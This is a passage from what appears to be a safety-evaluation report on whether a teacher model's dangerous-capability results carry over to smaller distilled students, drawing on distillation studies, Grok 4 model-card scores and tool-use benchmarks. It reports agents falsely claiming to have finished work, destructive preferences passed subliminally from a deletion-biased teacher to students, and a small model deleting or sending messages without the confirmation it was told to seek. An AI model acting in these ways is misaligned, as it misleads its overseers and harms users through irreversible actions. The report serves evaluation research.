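| Qwen2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

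Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short traces than long ones. Only those with up to 1.5 billion did better with the small teacher than the large one, and some of those differences are tiny. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, has 30 problems, so a single answer changes a student's average by about 0.7 points, which is nearly the whole difference between the two teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student.

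Li and colleagues suspect that the smallest students don't know enough mathematics to follow a strong teacher, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did show a smaller gap. The tokens that training affected most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so a small student may learn to write like a strong reasoner without learning to solve the problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short, compared with 40.3% on long traces alone and 43.4% on short traces alone.

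Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the Qwen part of the experiment and also reported each student's score from before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison was largely between students it had harmed to different degrees. The likely reason, they suggest, is that recent models already reason well after their ordinary training and have little to gain from these traces.

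They then looked for tasks on which a student had more to learn. From the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), they kept the 15 on which the teachers' average accuracy exceeded the students' by more than 30 points. The larger and smaller teachers were now Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the long and short reasoners were unchanged. Each student trained on every example its teacher had solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only the examples both teachers solved.

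Distillation helped consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison by teacher size and on 10 in the comparison by trace length. If there were a capacity gap, the weaker teacher would produce better students at the smallest sizes, and its advantage would shrink or reverse as the students grew. Kajitsuka and colleagues saw this pattern on 8 of the 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only 2 of the 10 when they differed in trace length.

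They nevertheless recommend the stronger teacher when two teachers differ a lot in performance, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets, with about 100 test questions each and mostly one training run per student. The stronger teacher also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples on these tasks, and most of its advantage disappeared when the students trained only on examples that both teachers had solved.

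The amount of training data largely explains why the two papers' results differ. Given the same problems, a very small student may learn less from a strong teacher's solutions than from a weaker teacher's. But a strong teacher solves more problems, and the extra examples can make up for this. Li and colleagues removed that advantage to isolate the effect of the reasoning itself. They also tested mathematics, where the students had little to gain from either teacher.

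For a safety evaluator, this means that a student model may reason poorly because it was trained on traces that didn't suit it, rather than because it is too small. Anyone with its weights could retrain it on more suitable ones.

### Training for one ability changes others

Developers often distill with a particular use in mind, such as programming. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, measured what this does to a student's other abilities. They distilled Llama 3.3 70B into Llama 3.1 8B, spent the whole training budget of each run on one of eight abilities, and then tested the student on all eight. The results form a matrix:

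T_ij(B) = s_j(student after B tokens of training on ability i) − s_j(student before training)

Here s_j is the score on ability j. The diagonal entries of the matrix are the gains on the ability that training targeted, and the other entries are the side effects on other abilities.

With 150 million tokens, the targeted ability gained 4.8 points on average and the others lost 1.6. The targeted ability gained less between 80 and 150 million tokens than between 20 and 80 million, while the harm to other abilities kept growing. These averages look low given that instruction following alone rose by around 20 points in the paper's score tables, so their direction is more reliable than their size. The training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the tests, though Cheng and colleagues excluded the test questions.

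They attribute this to abilities sharing weights. An update that improves programming also changes weights used for translation, so translation gets better or worse unless the two abilities happen to be independent. Their method, ReAD, divides the budget among abilities in 20 steps. Before each step, it estimates which abilities the final task still requires and penalises any allocation that has made one of them worse. At 150 million tokens, it matched the average gain from single-ability training and cut the average loss in other abilities to 0.4 points.

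A teacher's profile is therefore a poor guide to a student distilled for a narrow purpose. If that purpose was programming, abilities relevant to hacking may have improved while general scores slipped.

### Long inputs and instructions

The scores of ReAD's Llama students show how unevenly abilities respond to more distillation.

| Ability | Score after 20 million tokens | Score after 150 million tokens | Change |
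|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 58.0 | 78.2 | +20.2 |
| Mathematics | 21.1 | 35.2 | +14.1 |
| Languages other than English | 73.0 | 84.1 | +11.1 |
| General knowledge | 35.0 | 41.8 | +6.8 |
| Programming | 77.1 | 83.9 | +6.8 |
| Long inputs | 33.6 | 35.6 | +2.0 |
| Tool use | 29.8 | 31.3 | +1.5 |
| Scientific reasoning | 10.0 | 10.4 | +0.4 |

Each row has its own scale, so only changes within a row mean much. The rise in general knowledge scores is compatible with the storage limit, because those benchmarks also test problem-solving and the student model may not have reached that limit.

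Instruction following is probably easy to pass on because so many training examples demonstrate it. The teacher's answers keep to the requested length and format on every subject, and the rules involved need very little model capacity compared with facts. Before distillation, the Llama student scored 49 on instruction following and the teacher scored 90. Distillation closed about 70% of that gap, and about 80% for a Qwen student.

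The ability to use long inputs is harder to preserve. To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passage and keep it apart from many similar ones, and a smaller network usually has fewer and narrower internal channels for this. The training data may not help much either, since a transfer set of short exchanges gives the student no practice with long documents. If the student does handle long inputs well, a user can make up for its lost facts by pasting in the relevant papers, but a biology test without documents would not measure this.

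### One student and three teachers

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) compared three teachers for the same student model, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The task was to turn a news article into a short summary and five labels, such as tone and urgency. The teachers were an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 family, an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and gpt-oss-120b, which a commercial service ran and supplemented with synthetic examples. The students trained on about 400 articles with the teachers' final answers but not their reasoning. Three AI models from other families graded the results on 93 new articles.

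| Measure (%) | Before distillation | Reasoning 8B teacher | Ordinary 8B teacher | 120B teacher with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary checks passed | 56 | 75 | 57 | 71 |
| Labels correct | 48 | 55 | 58 | 66 |
| Summaries faithful to the article | 70 | 73 | 78 | 66 |
| Same, short articles only | 64 | 55 | 74 | 36 |

The reasoning teacher's students wrote much better summaries than the original model, while the ordinary teacher's students improved on it by less than a point. The 120-billion-parameter teacher produced the best labels, but its student invented details most often when the article was short. Because there were only 22 short articles, Chaganti takes that result to indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. This teacher differed from the others in size and training data, and Chaganti trained only one student from it, so the study can't separate the effects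 of the two.

The reasoning teacher's students improved more at the form of a summary than at its faithfulness to the article. The share of summaries with the right length rose from 70% to 96%, close to the teacher's 98%, but the share that were faithful rose only from 70% to 73%, compared with the teacher's 96%. An evaluator who judged these students by how professional their answers looked would overrate them.

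Evaluations could also underrate a small model's abilities. On the tone label, the original small model scored 33% before distillation, and the reasoning teacher's students averaged 34%. With two or three examples in its prompt, the original model reached 75%, so it could evidently do the task, but neither plain prompting nor distillation had brought the ability out.

Chaganti trained three students from each of the two 8-billion-parameter teachers, changing only the random seed among each teacher's students. The reasoning teacher's students ranged from 12% to 58% accuracy on the tone label, so even a result measured on one student may not hold for another student of the same teacher.

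### Unfamiliar tasks

On a task unlike anything in the transfer set, a student has to rely on its own ability to generalise, and a smaller network has less room for rare patterns. In the Kajitsuka experiments, the gap between large and small models was much wider on BBH than on mathematics. The teachers' average lead was more than 30 points on 15 of the 23 BBH tasks, but on none of the mathematics benchmarks. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose BBH because its tasks probably depend on patterns that a model can't infer from general knowledge.

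Unusual inputs can have the same effect within a familiar task. The reasoning teacher's students passed 78% of the summary checks on Chaganti's longer articles and 66% on the short ones, while the teacher dropped only from 89% to 86%.

These are reasons to expect a student to do worse than its teacher in a novel attack, but the disadvantage may not last. Distillation improved the BBH students on most tasks with at most about 150 training examples per task. An attacker who can fine-tune a student, or fit a few worked examples into its prompt, may be able to teach it an unfamiliar task. A developer who relies on the student's weakness at new tasks should test it after a small amount of such training.

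### Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast

None of these experiments tested dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month apart, give results for Grok 4 and the quicker, cheaper Grok 4 Fast on the same biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests, with safeguards removed. xAI doesn't say that it distilled Fast from Grok 4. It describes training on a general body of data, then on various tasks, tool use and examples of correct refusals. Fast may therefore be a related model that wasn't distilled from Grok 4.

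| Test | What it covers | Grok 4, developer interface | Grok 4, web version | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 39.0% |
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% | 71% | 54.5% |
| WMDP Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 87% | 88% | 85.2% |
| WMDP Chem | Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 83% | 85% | 77.5% |
| WMDP Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 79% | – | 81.4% |
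| CyBench | Solving hacking challenges with tools | 43% | – | 30.0% |

xAI concludes that Fast "approaches but remains below the dual-use capabilities of Grok 4". That is right for five of the six tests, but on WMDP Cyber Fast scored about 2 points higher. The difference is small and could be chance, yet the other cybersecurity test went clearly the other way. There Fast solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges and Grok 4 about 17. Someone who had seen only the question set would have judged Fast the equal of Grok 4 in cybersecurity, and someone who had seen only the challenges would have judged it much weaker.

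In biology, Fast stayed within 2 points of Grok 4 on the WMDP knowledge questions but scored 5.5 points lower on troubleshooting and 8 points lower on finding errors in protocols. This seems to conflict with the finding that small models lose facts first, but WMDP is multiple-choice, and recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it. Its questions may also draw mostly on well-published material, which a smaller model would keep.

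On VCT, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the web version. xAI doesn't explain this 11-point difference, which is twice the difference between Grok 4's developer-interface score and Fast's score. A comparison between two models means little unless the evaluator runs both in the same way.

Despite its lower scores, Fast still scored above human experts on both benchmarks. It was just above the expert score xAI gives for BioLP-Bench (38.4%) and far above the one for VCT (22.1%). A developer who treated the expert level as a warning line would therefore have reached the same decision about both models.

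### From an average to a single ability

Averaged over the six tests, Grok 4 scored 66.5% through the developer interface and Fast scored 61.3%, a drop of 5.2 points. The individual changes ranged from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, roughly the same size as the average drop. If the changes follow a bell curve, roughly one test in six should show no drop, and one of the six did. Six tests on one pair of models can't establish a general rate, but they show why an average drop should be compared with the variation between tests. If the average drop had been 15 points with the same variation, a gain on any similar test would have been very unlikely.

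One ability can improve a lot even when the average score drops slightly. If the average of k equally weighted tests falls by D, one score can still have risen by x, as long as the others fell by a total of kD + x. With eight tests and an average drop of 5 points, a student could be 10 points better at hacking if it were about 7 points worse at each of the other seven. The ReAD experiments showed a milder version of this effect, in which training for one ability raised it by 4.8 points and lowered the other seven by 1.6 on average, so the average over all eight fell by about 0.8 points.

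A developer can therefore use a large, consistent drop as evidence about a dangerous ability if that ability resembles the ones in the average and the student received no special training for it. The average provides hardly any evidence about an ability that the training targeted or that none of the benchmarks measured. In those cases, the developer needs to test both models on the ability itself, using the same set-up.

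## Tool use and failure rates on long tasks

Long tasks, such as breaking into a network or planning a laboratory procedure, tend to widen the gap between a student model and its teacher, because a student that is almost as accurate at each step can be much worse at finishing the whole task. Tools can narrow the gap, because a search engine supplies facts that the student lacks and a program does calculations that it would get wrong.

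### How small differences per step grow

Suppose a task has n steps and one uncorrected error makes it fail. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, a teacher with p = 0.99 succeeds 61% of the time and a student with p = 0.97 succeeds 22% of the time.

Models also repair some of their errors. If a model repairs a share r of them, it finishes with probability

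[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

A teacher that repairs 80% of its errors succeeds 90% of the time, while a student that repairs 50% succeeds 47% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula without repair to find the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

The table uses s = 0.5. The last row replaces p with the share of steps that end correctly after repair.

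| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Steps right at the first try | 99% | 97% |
| Share of errors the model repairs | 80% | 50% |
| Success over 50 steps, without repair | 61% | 22% |
| Success over 50 steps, with repair | 90% | 47% |
| Length at which half of attempts succeed, without repair | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| Length at which half of attempts succeed, with repair | 346 steps | 46 steps |

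If these assumptions hold, they support the upper-bound inference. A student that is slightly less accurate and no better at repairing errors should complete far fewer long attacks than its teacher, even when the two score similarly on short tests. But the repair rate depends partly on the scaffold. Software that checked each result and prompted a retry might raise the student's repair rate to 80%. The student would then finish 74% of the time, which is below the teacher's 90% but well above the teacher's 61% without repair.

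Sinha and colleagues also tested how size affects long tasks when the model needs neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words to numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two with 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first step, so most would have scored about the same on a single-step test. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller models dropped sooner.

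### Where independence fails

The accuracy of each step in that experiment also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history lowered the model's accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly with a long, correct history, but errors still made them worse. A student that makes more mistakes would therefore fall behind faster than pⁿ predicts. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, so an evaluator who switches off a student's reasoning may exaggerate its weakness on long tasks.

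Errors can also share a cause. An agent that misreads the goal at the start may fail even if it carries out every later step correctly, and one that reads the goal correctly may succeed every time. Multiplying 50 separate probabilities then gives an inaccurate picture of how both models perform.

Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during real tasks. METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more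 flexible curve to METR's data and found that, for every model, the chance of failure seemed to decline as the task went on.

Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve can't show what happens within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to decline even if it is constant within each task, just as a mixture of two radioactive substances decays more and more slowly although each substance's rate stays the same. Zhao instead looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agree. For five frontier models in the older version of METR's data, this gave evidence against a constant or declining risk within tasks. The results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer version they depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

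This dispute matters to a developer who wants to predict a student's performance on long tasks from its performance on short ones. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. Testing both the teacher and the student on tasks as long as the threat requires is safer than extrapolating from short ones.

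### What search and code change

A student stores fewer facts than its teacher, so it is at a particular disadvantage on closed-book tests, where it has no tools. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that disadvantage tools remove, using Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher and four smaller models from the same family as students.

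The teacher attempted 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. One group of students trained on its trajectories (its reasoning, its actions and their results), excluding those that led to wrong answers. The agents could search a copy of Wikipedia and run code, in at most five steps. A second group learned only from the teacher's written reasoning and had no tools. The table compares the two groups on all eight benchmarks, and separately on the factual benchmark HotpotQA and on GSM-Hard, which tests arithmetic with large numbers.

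| Model | Average of eight, no tools | Average of eight, tools | HotpotQA, no tools | HotpotQA, tools | GSM-Hard, no tools | GSM-Hard, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32B | 39.5 | 46.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Student, 7B | 33.5 | 39.9 | 31.0 | 51.2 | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Student, 3B | 27.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 64.2 |
| Student, 1.5B | 21.2 | 28.0 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 51.0 | 54.8 |
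| Student, 0.5B | 13.6 | 19.2 | 13.2 | 34.6 | 28.6 | 31.2 |

Tools helped the students a great deal, but they also helped the teacher, and on average the 3-billion-parameter student was 11.8 points behind the teacher without tools and 12.4 points behind with them. On the factual questions in HotpotQA, tools raised the student's score from 73% of the teacher's to 86%. Code narrowed its gap on large-number arithmetic from 17.8 points to 12.2. A closed-book test can therefore overstate the student's relative weakness, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the gap to disappear. The comparison also somewhat favours the students, because Kang and colleagues trained them to use the tools and only prompted the teacher.

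Comparing a student with its teacher is much riskier when the student has tools and the teacher lacked them. On HotpotQA, a 1.5-billion-parameter student with search scored 43.0, while a teacher about 20 times its size scored 36.8 without search.

Small models may need training before tools help them. Before distillation, giving the models tools lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 29.2 to 21.2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 20.3 to 7.9. This was often because they wrote code that was wrong or wouldn't run. Training on a modest set of examples reversed the drop. An evaluator who gave tools to a small model without this training could easily conclude that it was no good as an agent, but an attacker with the weights could train it as Kang and colleagues did.

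### Tool calls in models of different sizes

To use a tool, a model must decide whether it needs one, choose it, write the call in the right format and keep track of what has changed. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests these skills, and *TinyLLM* (2025) reports results for three sizes of Qwen3. Overall accuracy was 62.0% at 4 billion parameters, 55.5% at 1.7 billion and 45.8% at 0.6 billion. On conversations that require calls over several turns, the same models scored 35.3%, 16.9% and 1.4%. The smallest model's overall score was about three-quarters of the largest model's, but its multi-turn score was only 4% of the largest model's. Errors that compound from turn to turn would produce this pattern, although long conversations also test memory for earlier results.

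The trend continues above 4 billion parameters. *GenesisFunc* (2026) found that BFCL scores rose steadily with size across Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training on tool calls raised the scores at every size, but the larger models kept their advantage. However, the difference can be small on simple calls. In *AuditKIT* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did about equally well when a question needed a call. The larger model more often recognised that no tool was suitable, but with 100 questions per category, that difference could be due to chance.

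Targeted training can matter more than size. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on simulated office work such as managing a calendar and email. Qwen3-4B improved from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in its training, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of task. Three other small models, one of them Qwen3-1.7B, scored between 4% and 25% on the familiar tasks before training and between 69% and 99% afterwards, so all three ended up above Qwen3-4B's score before training. A developer who has trained a student specifically on tool use therefore can't assume that its teacher is still better at it.

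The number of tool calls is a poor measure of skill. On the scientific problems in *SciAgentGym* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.6 calls on average and got 23.4% right, while GPT-5 made 3.4 calls and got 41.3% right. The models differ in more than size, but an agent can evidently make many calls while making little progress.

### Learning to recover from errors

Ordinary distillation gives a student model little practice at recovering from mistakes. Developers often train the student only on trajectories in which the teacher succeeded, and a good teacher makes few of the mistakes that the student will make. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a resulting shift towards collecting guidance from the teacher in situations that the student itself reaches.

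Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, compared two ways of training a student model from a teacher. Teacher and student were copies of the same model, so they did not differ in size, but the teacher also received written guidance about the task. Some students learned from the teacher's own trajectories. Others began the task themselves, and the teacher showed them what to do next. The earlier steps contained an uncorrected error in 14–19% of the examples taken from teacher trajectories and 83–85% of those begun by the student.

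Gao and colleagues then started students from histories that contained errors, using 100 in each of three environments. Students trained on trajectories in which the teacher took over from a student corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. Students trained on the teacher's own trajectories did well from a fresh start, but from histories with errors they did little better than the students that had scored worst on the ordinary test, a weakness that ordinary success rates would not have revealed.

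There is some evidence that smaller models recover less well from invalid tool calls. *MENTOR* (2025) found that these calls reduced a small model's accuracy much more than a larger one's. In one of its examples, the small model had the right answer after three calls, made two unnecessary and faulty calls to check it, and then abandoned the answer.

Size alone does not reliably predict recovery, though. *SecondChance* (2026) placed agents in situations where something had already gone wrong. When agents had a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B completed more recoveries than the larger Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. These models come from different families, and the smaller ones may have had better training. Without a plan, no model fully recovered in more than 21% of cases in any environment, although many of the errors had no known fix. Repair rates of 80% and 50% may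 therefore be much too optimistic for errors that have already changed the agent's surroundings.

Developers can also distill recovery directly. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a smaller student took over deciding how to recover from failures, while the rest of the agent stayed the same. After training on situations from its own attempts, the student scored 4.7 points higher than the matched teacher. If a safety argument relies on the student being worse at recovery, the developer needs to test how well the student recovers.

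### Where a student's failures come from

A student model can fail because it learned a faulty behavior from its teacher's trajectories, or because it is too small to do what the teacher did. Developers may already have seen the first kind of failure when they tested the teacher, but the second kind appears only in the student, so the teacher's results can't reveal it.

| Failure | What the agent does | Likely origin in a student |
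|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | Writes a call that the tool can't read | Mainly reduced size, though settings and training can fix much of it |
| Wrong tool | Picks an unsuitable tool, or calls one when none fits | Training data and reduced size |
| Lost goal | Repeats actions without getting closer to the goal | Reduced size and too little practice with errors |
| False report of success | Claims to have finished when it hasn't | Possibly inherited, since large models do it too |
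| Early stopping | Settles for too little information or gives up | Partly reduced size |

Most of the evidence compares unrelated models or looks at small ones alone, so these origins are only judged likely. The evidence that reduced size causes failures is strongest for malformed calls. In Kang's experiments, smaller students wrote more code that failed to run, although all of them had learned from the same teacher. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) examined 658 failures by models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and found that 89% were calls whose format the software couldn't recover. Only 4% failed first because of the wrong tool, but the evaluation stopped at the first error, so a malformed call could hide a wrong choice of tool. A model can also fail at calls it is able to make. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed all 20 weather requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but succeeded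 on 70% when it chose tokens with some randomness.

Tool choice seems to depend heavily on training examples. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on its trajectories. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. Bad examples can hurt performance more than reduced size does. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a small model learned not to call tools from stock refusals in public training data, which cut its score on one part of BFCL from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing those examples brought the score back up to 84.8.

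An agent that loses track of its goal often still appears to be working. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a Qwen3-1.7B student repeating similar, useless searches on a task where its teacher, GPT-4.1, made steady progress. This compares teacher and student directly, but it is only one example. Larger models also repeat themselves. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), retrying the same tool was the most common response to a failed call in every model tested, accounting for 44–76% of cases.

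False reports of success are also common among larger models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found them in 76% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that frontier agents often leave work undone and report it misleadingly. It suggests, but doesn't test, that training may reward the appearance of completion. A student could copy false claims of success from its teacher. Filtering out failed trajectories might not prevent this, because every remaining example would end with a claim of success, leaving the student no honest reports of failure to learn from. Neither study measured whether students learn false reporting from their teachers.

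On early stopping, Kang and colleagues found that smaller student models searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they retrieved, even when it didn't contain the answer. The students all learned from the same teacher, which suggests that size contributed to the difference. Giving up outright is less common. In *Beyond Function Calling*, agents ended the task immediately after a failed call less than 12% of the time.

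A false report or an early stop harms a legitimate user but can also hinder a malicious one. Developers shouldn't rely on either as protection against misuse, because a scaffold that checks the result and sends the agent back to work can correct both.

### Destructive actions passed on from the teacher

A student can also inherit a dangerous preference that nobody can see in its training data. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with a deliberately biased teacher:

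1. They trained a Llama model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account.
2. This teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files or producing reports.
3. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "clear".
4. The student trained only on the remaining plans.
5. Dang and colleagues gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or choose a milder action.

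An 8-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A 3-billion-parameter student with the same teacher did so in 16.6% of trials, compared with 3.6% for the original. The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the larger student and from 0% to 28% for the smaller.

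Part of the increase came from distillation in general, which taught students to act immediately instead of investigating first. To separate this effect from the teacher's bias, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, replacing destructive actions with reversible ones. They also built a simulation in which tool calls took effect and agents could investigate before acting.

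| Model | Destructive action first | Episodes in which something was destroyed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 8B student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 8B student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| 8B student of the deletion-biased 8B teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |
| Original 3B model | 12.4% | 25.0% |
| 3B student of the deletion-biased 8B teacher | 31.3% | 40.9% |

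The comparison among the 8-billion-parameter students is good evidence that the bias itself passed from teacher to student. The smaller student also became more destructive, but it had no equivalent control, so general effects of distillation may explain part of its increase. A second AI model checked the filtered plans for destructive intent and removed only one of 1,200, and the bias was no weaker afterwards. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the bias. In a separate test on realistic command-line tasks, a student showed a related bias in only 2 of 26 cases, which they regard as too few to distinguish from noise.

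Dang and colleagues deliberately installed a strong bias, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a mild, accidental preference would spread. When the prompt forbade destructive actions, the students took them in only 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition. Still, a developer can't rule out inherited behaviour by reading the training data or by evaluating the teacher's capabilities, since a capability evaluation doesn't measure preferences. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks.

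Small models can be careless without any such teacher. In one of Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, the original Qwen3-4B deleted something or sent a message 94 times without the user's confirmation, despite instructions to ask for it. After training, the models asked for confirmation, but they did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. A good safety record with one set of tools therefore may not carry over to another, even for the same model.

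### One attempt, every attempt or any attempt

An average success rate hides how successes are spread over repeated runs. Evaluators use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and "pass^k" for the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If the teacher succeeds on 60% of attempts and the student on 40%, their chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts are similar, at 99% and 92%. The teacher is much more likely to succeed on all five, with an 8% chance compared with the student's 1%.

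The right measure depends on the threat:

- For finding a software vulnerability, the best of many attempts matters, because one success is enough and a student is cheap to run many times.
- For a covert operation that must go unnoticed, or a legitimate agent that handles customer records every day, reliability over all attempts matters, because one mistake can do the damage.
- For mass fraud, average success matters, because each additional victim adds to the harm. It is also a reasonable measure for laboratory work in which time and materials allow only one attempt.

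Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and solved 25% of tasks in all eight attempts, where independent attempts would have given 2%. The share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts is lower than independence would predict. On the office tasks in Gao and colleagues' study, one Qwen3-8B student averaged 74.8% per attempt and solved 84.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with a predicted 98%. The untrained model averaged 7.0% and solved only 8.1% at least once.

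Evaluators therefore need repeated runs of the same tasks on both models to find out how much extra attempts help each one. If a model succeeds in c of n runs on a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives these estimates for k attempts, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, it has an estimated 83% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding all three times. These estimates assume that a failed attempt doesn't change the conditions for the next one. An evaluator can reset a practice network between runs, but a real attacker's first failure may lock the account or alert the defenders.

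## Carrying over results from studies with human participants

A study with human participants measures what people achieve with a model's help, so its result depends on the people as well as the model. A student that scores below its teacher on benchmarks will usually help people less, but users may find it clearer, question its answers more carefully or run into fewer refusals. A developer who applies the results of the teacher's study to the student therefore has to consider how people use both models.

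### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let s₀ be the success rate of participants who have only the baseline, such as internet search, and s₁ the success rate of those who also have the model. Researchers usually report uplift in one of two ways:

difference = s₁ − s₀ and ratio = s₁ / s₀

If a model raises success from 5% to 15%, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 3. If it raises success from 40% to 60%, the uplift is 20 points but only a factor of 1.5. An analyst can use the difference to estimate the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, that is 100 in the first case and 200 in the second. When the test is much easier than a real attack, an analyst can multiply a guess at the real success rate without the model by the ratio, but the ratio may not be the same on the harder task.

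Some studies report an odds ratio, which compares s₁/(1 − s₁) with s₀/(1 − s₀). It is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare in both groups and larger when success is common. An increase in the success rate from 40% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 2.25, which a reader could mistake for success more than doubling.

The choice of measure can determine whether a model can cross a threshold at all. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic set two thresholds for a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Uplift of 5 times or more (or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more) would mean significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The control group then scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have given an uplift of only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the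 two groups' scores, the 0.8 threshold could not be reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic argues for comparing AI help with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. For its weapons threshold, it uses the tools people had in 2023 as the baseline. A small model released in 2026 could give large uplift over a 2023 search engine and none over models that anyone can already download. Uplift therefore depends on the person, the task and the baseline as well as the model, so a developer who carries a figure over to a student model has to keep the other three fixed.

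### From the model's answers to the user's success

A simple calculation shows how the user affects the result. Suppose that the model gives right advice with probability a, and that the user follows right advice with probability h and wrong advice with probability w. Following right advice leads to success and following wrong advice leads to failure. A user who ignores the advice falls back on the internet and succeeds with probability s₀. If the model's errors are unrelated to the gaps in what the internet offers, then

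s₁ − s₀ = a · h · (1 − s₀) − (1 − a) · w · s₀

The user gains from right advice where the internet alone would not have been enough, and loses from wrong advice where it would have been. A novice who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often, so h = w and the uplift simplifies to h · (a − s₀).

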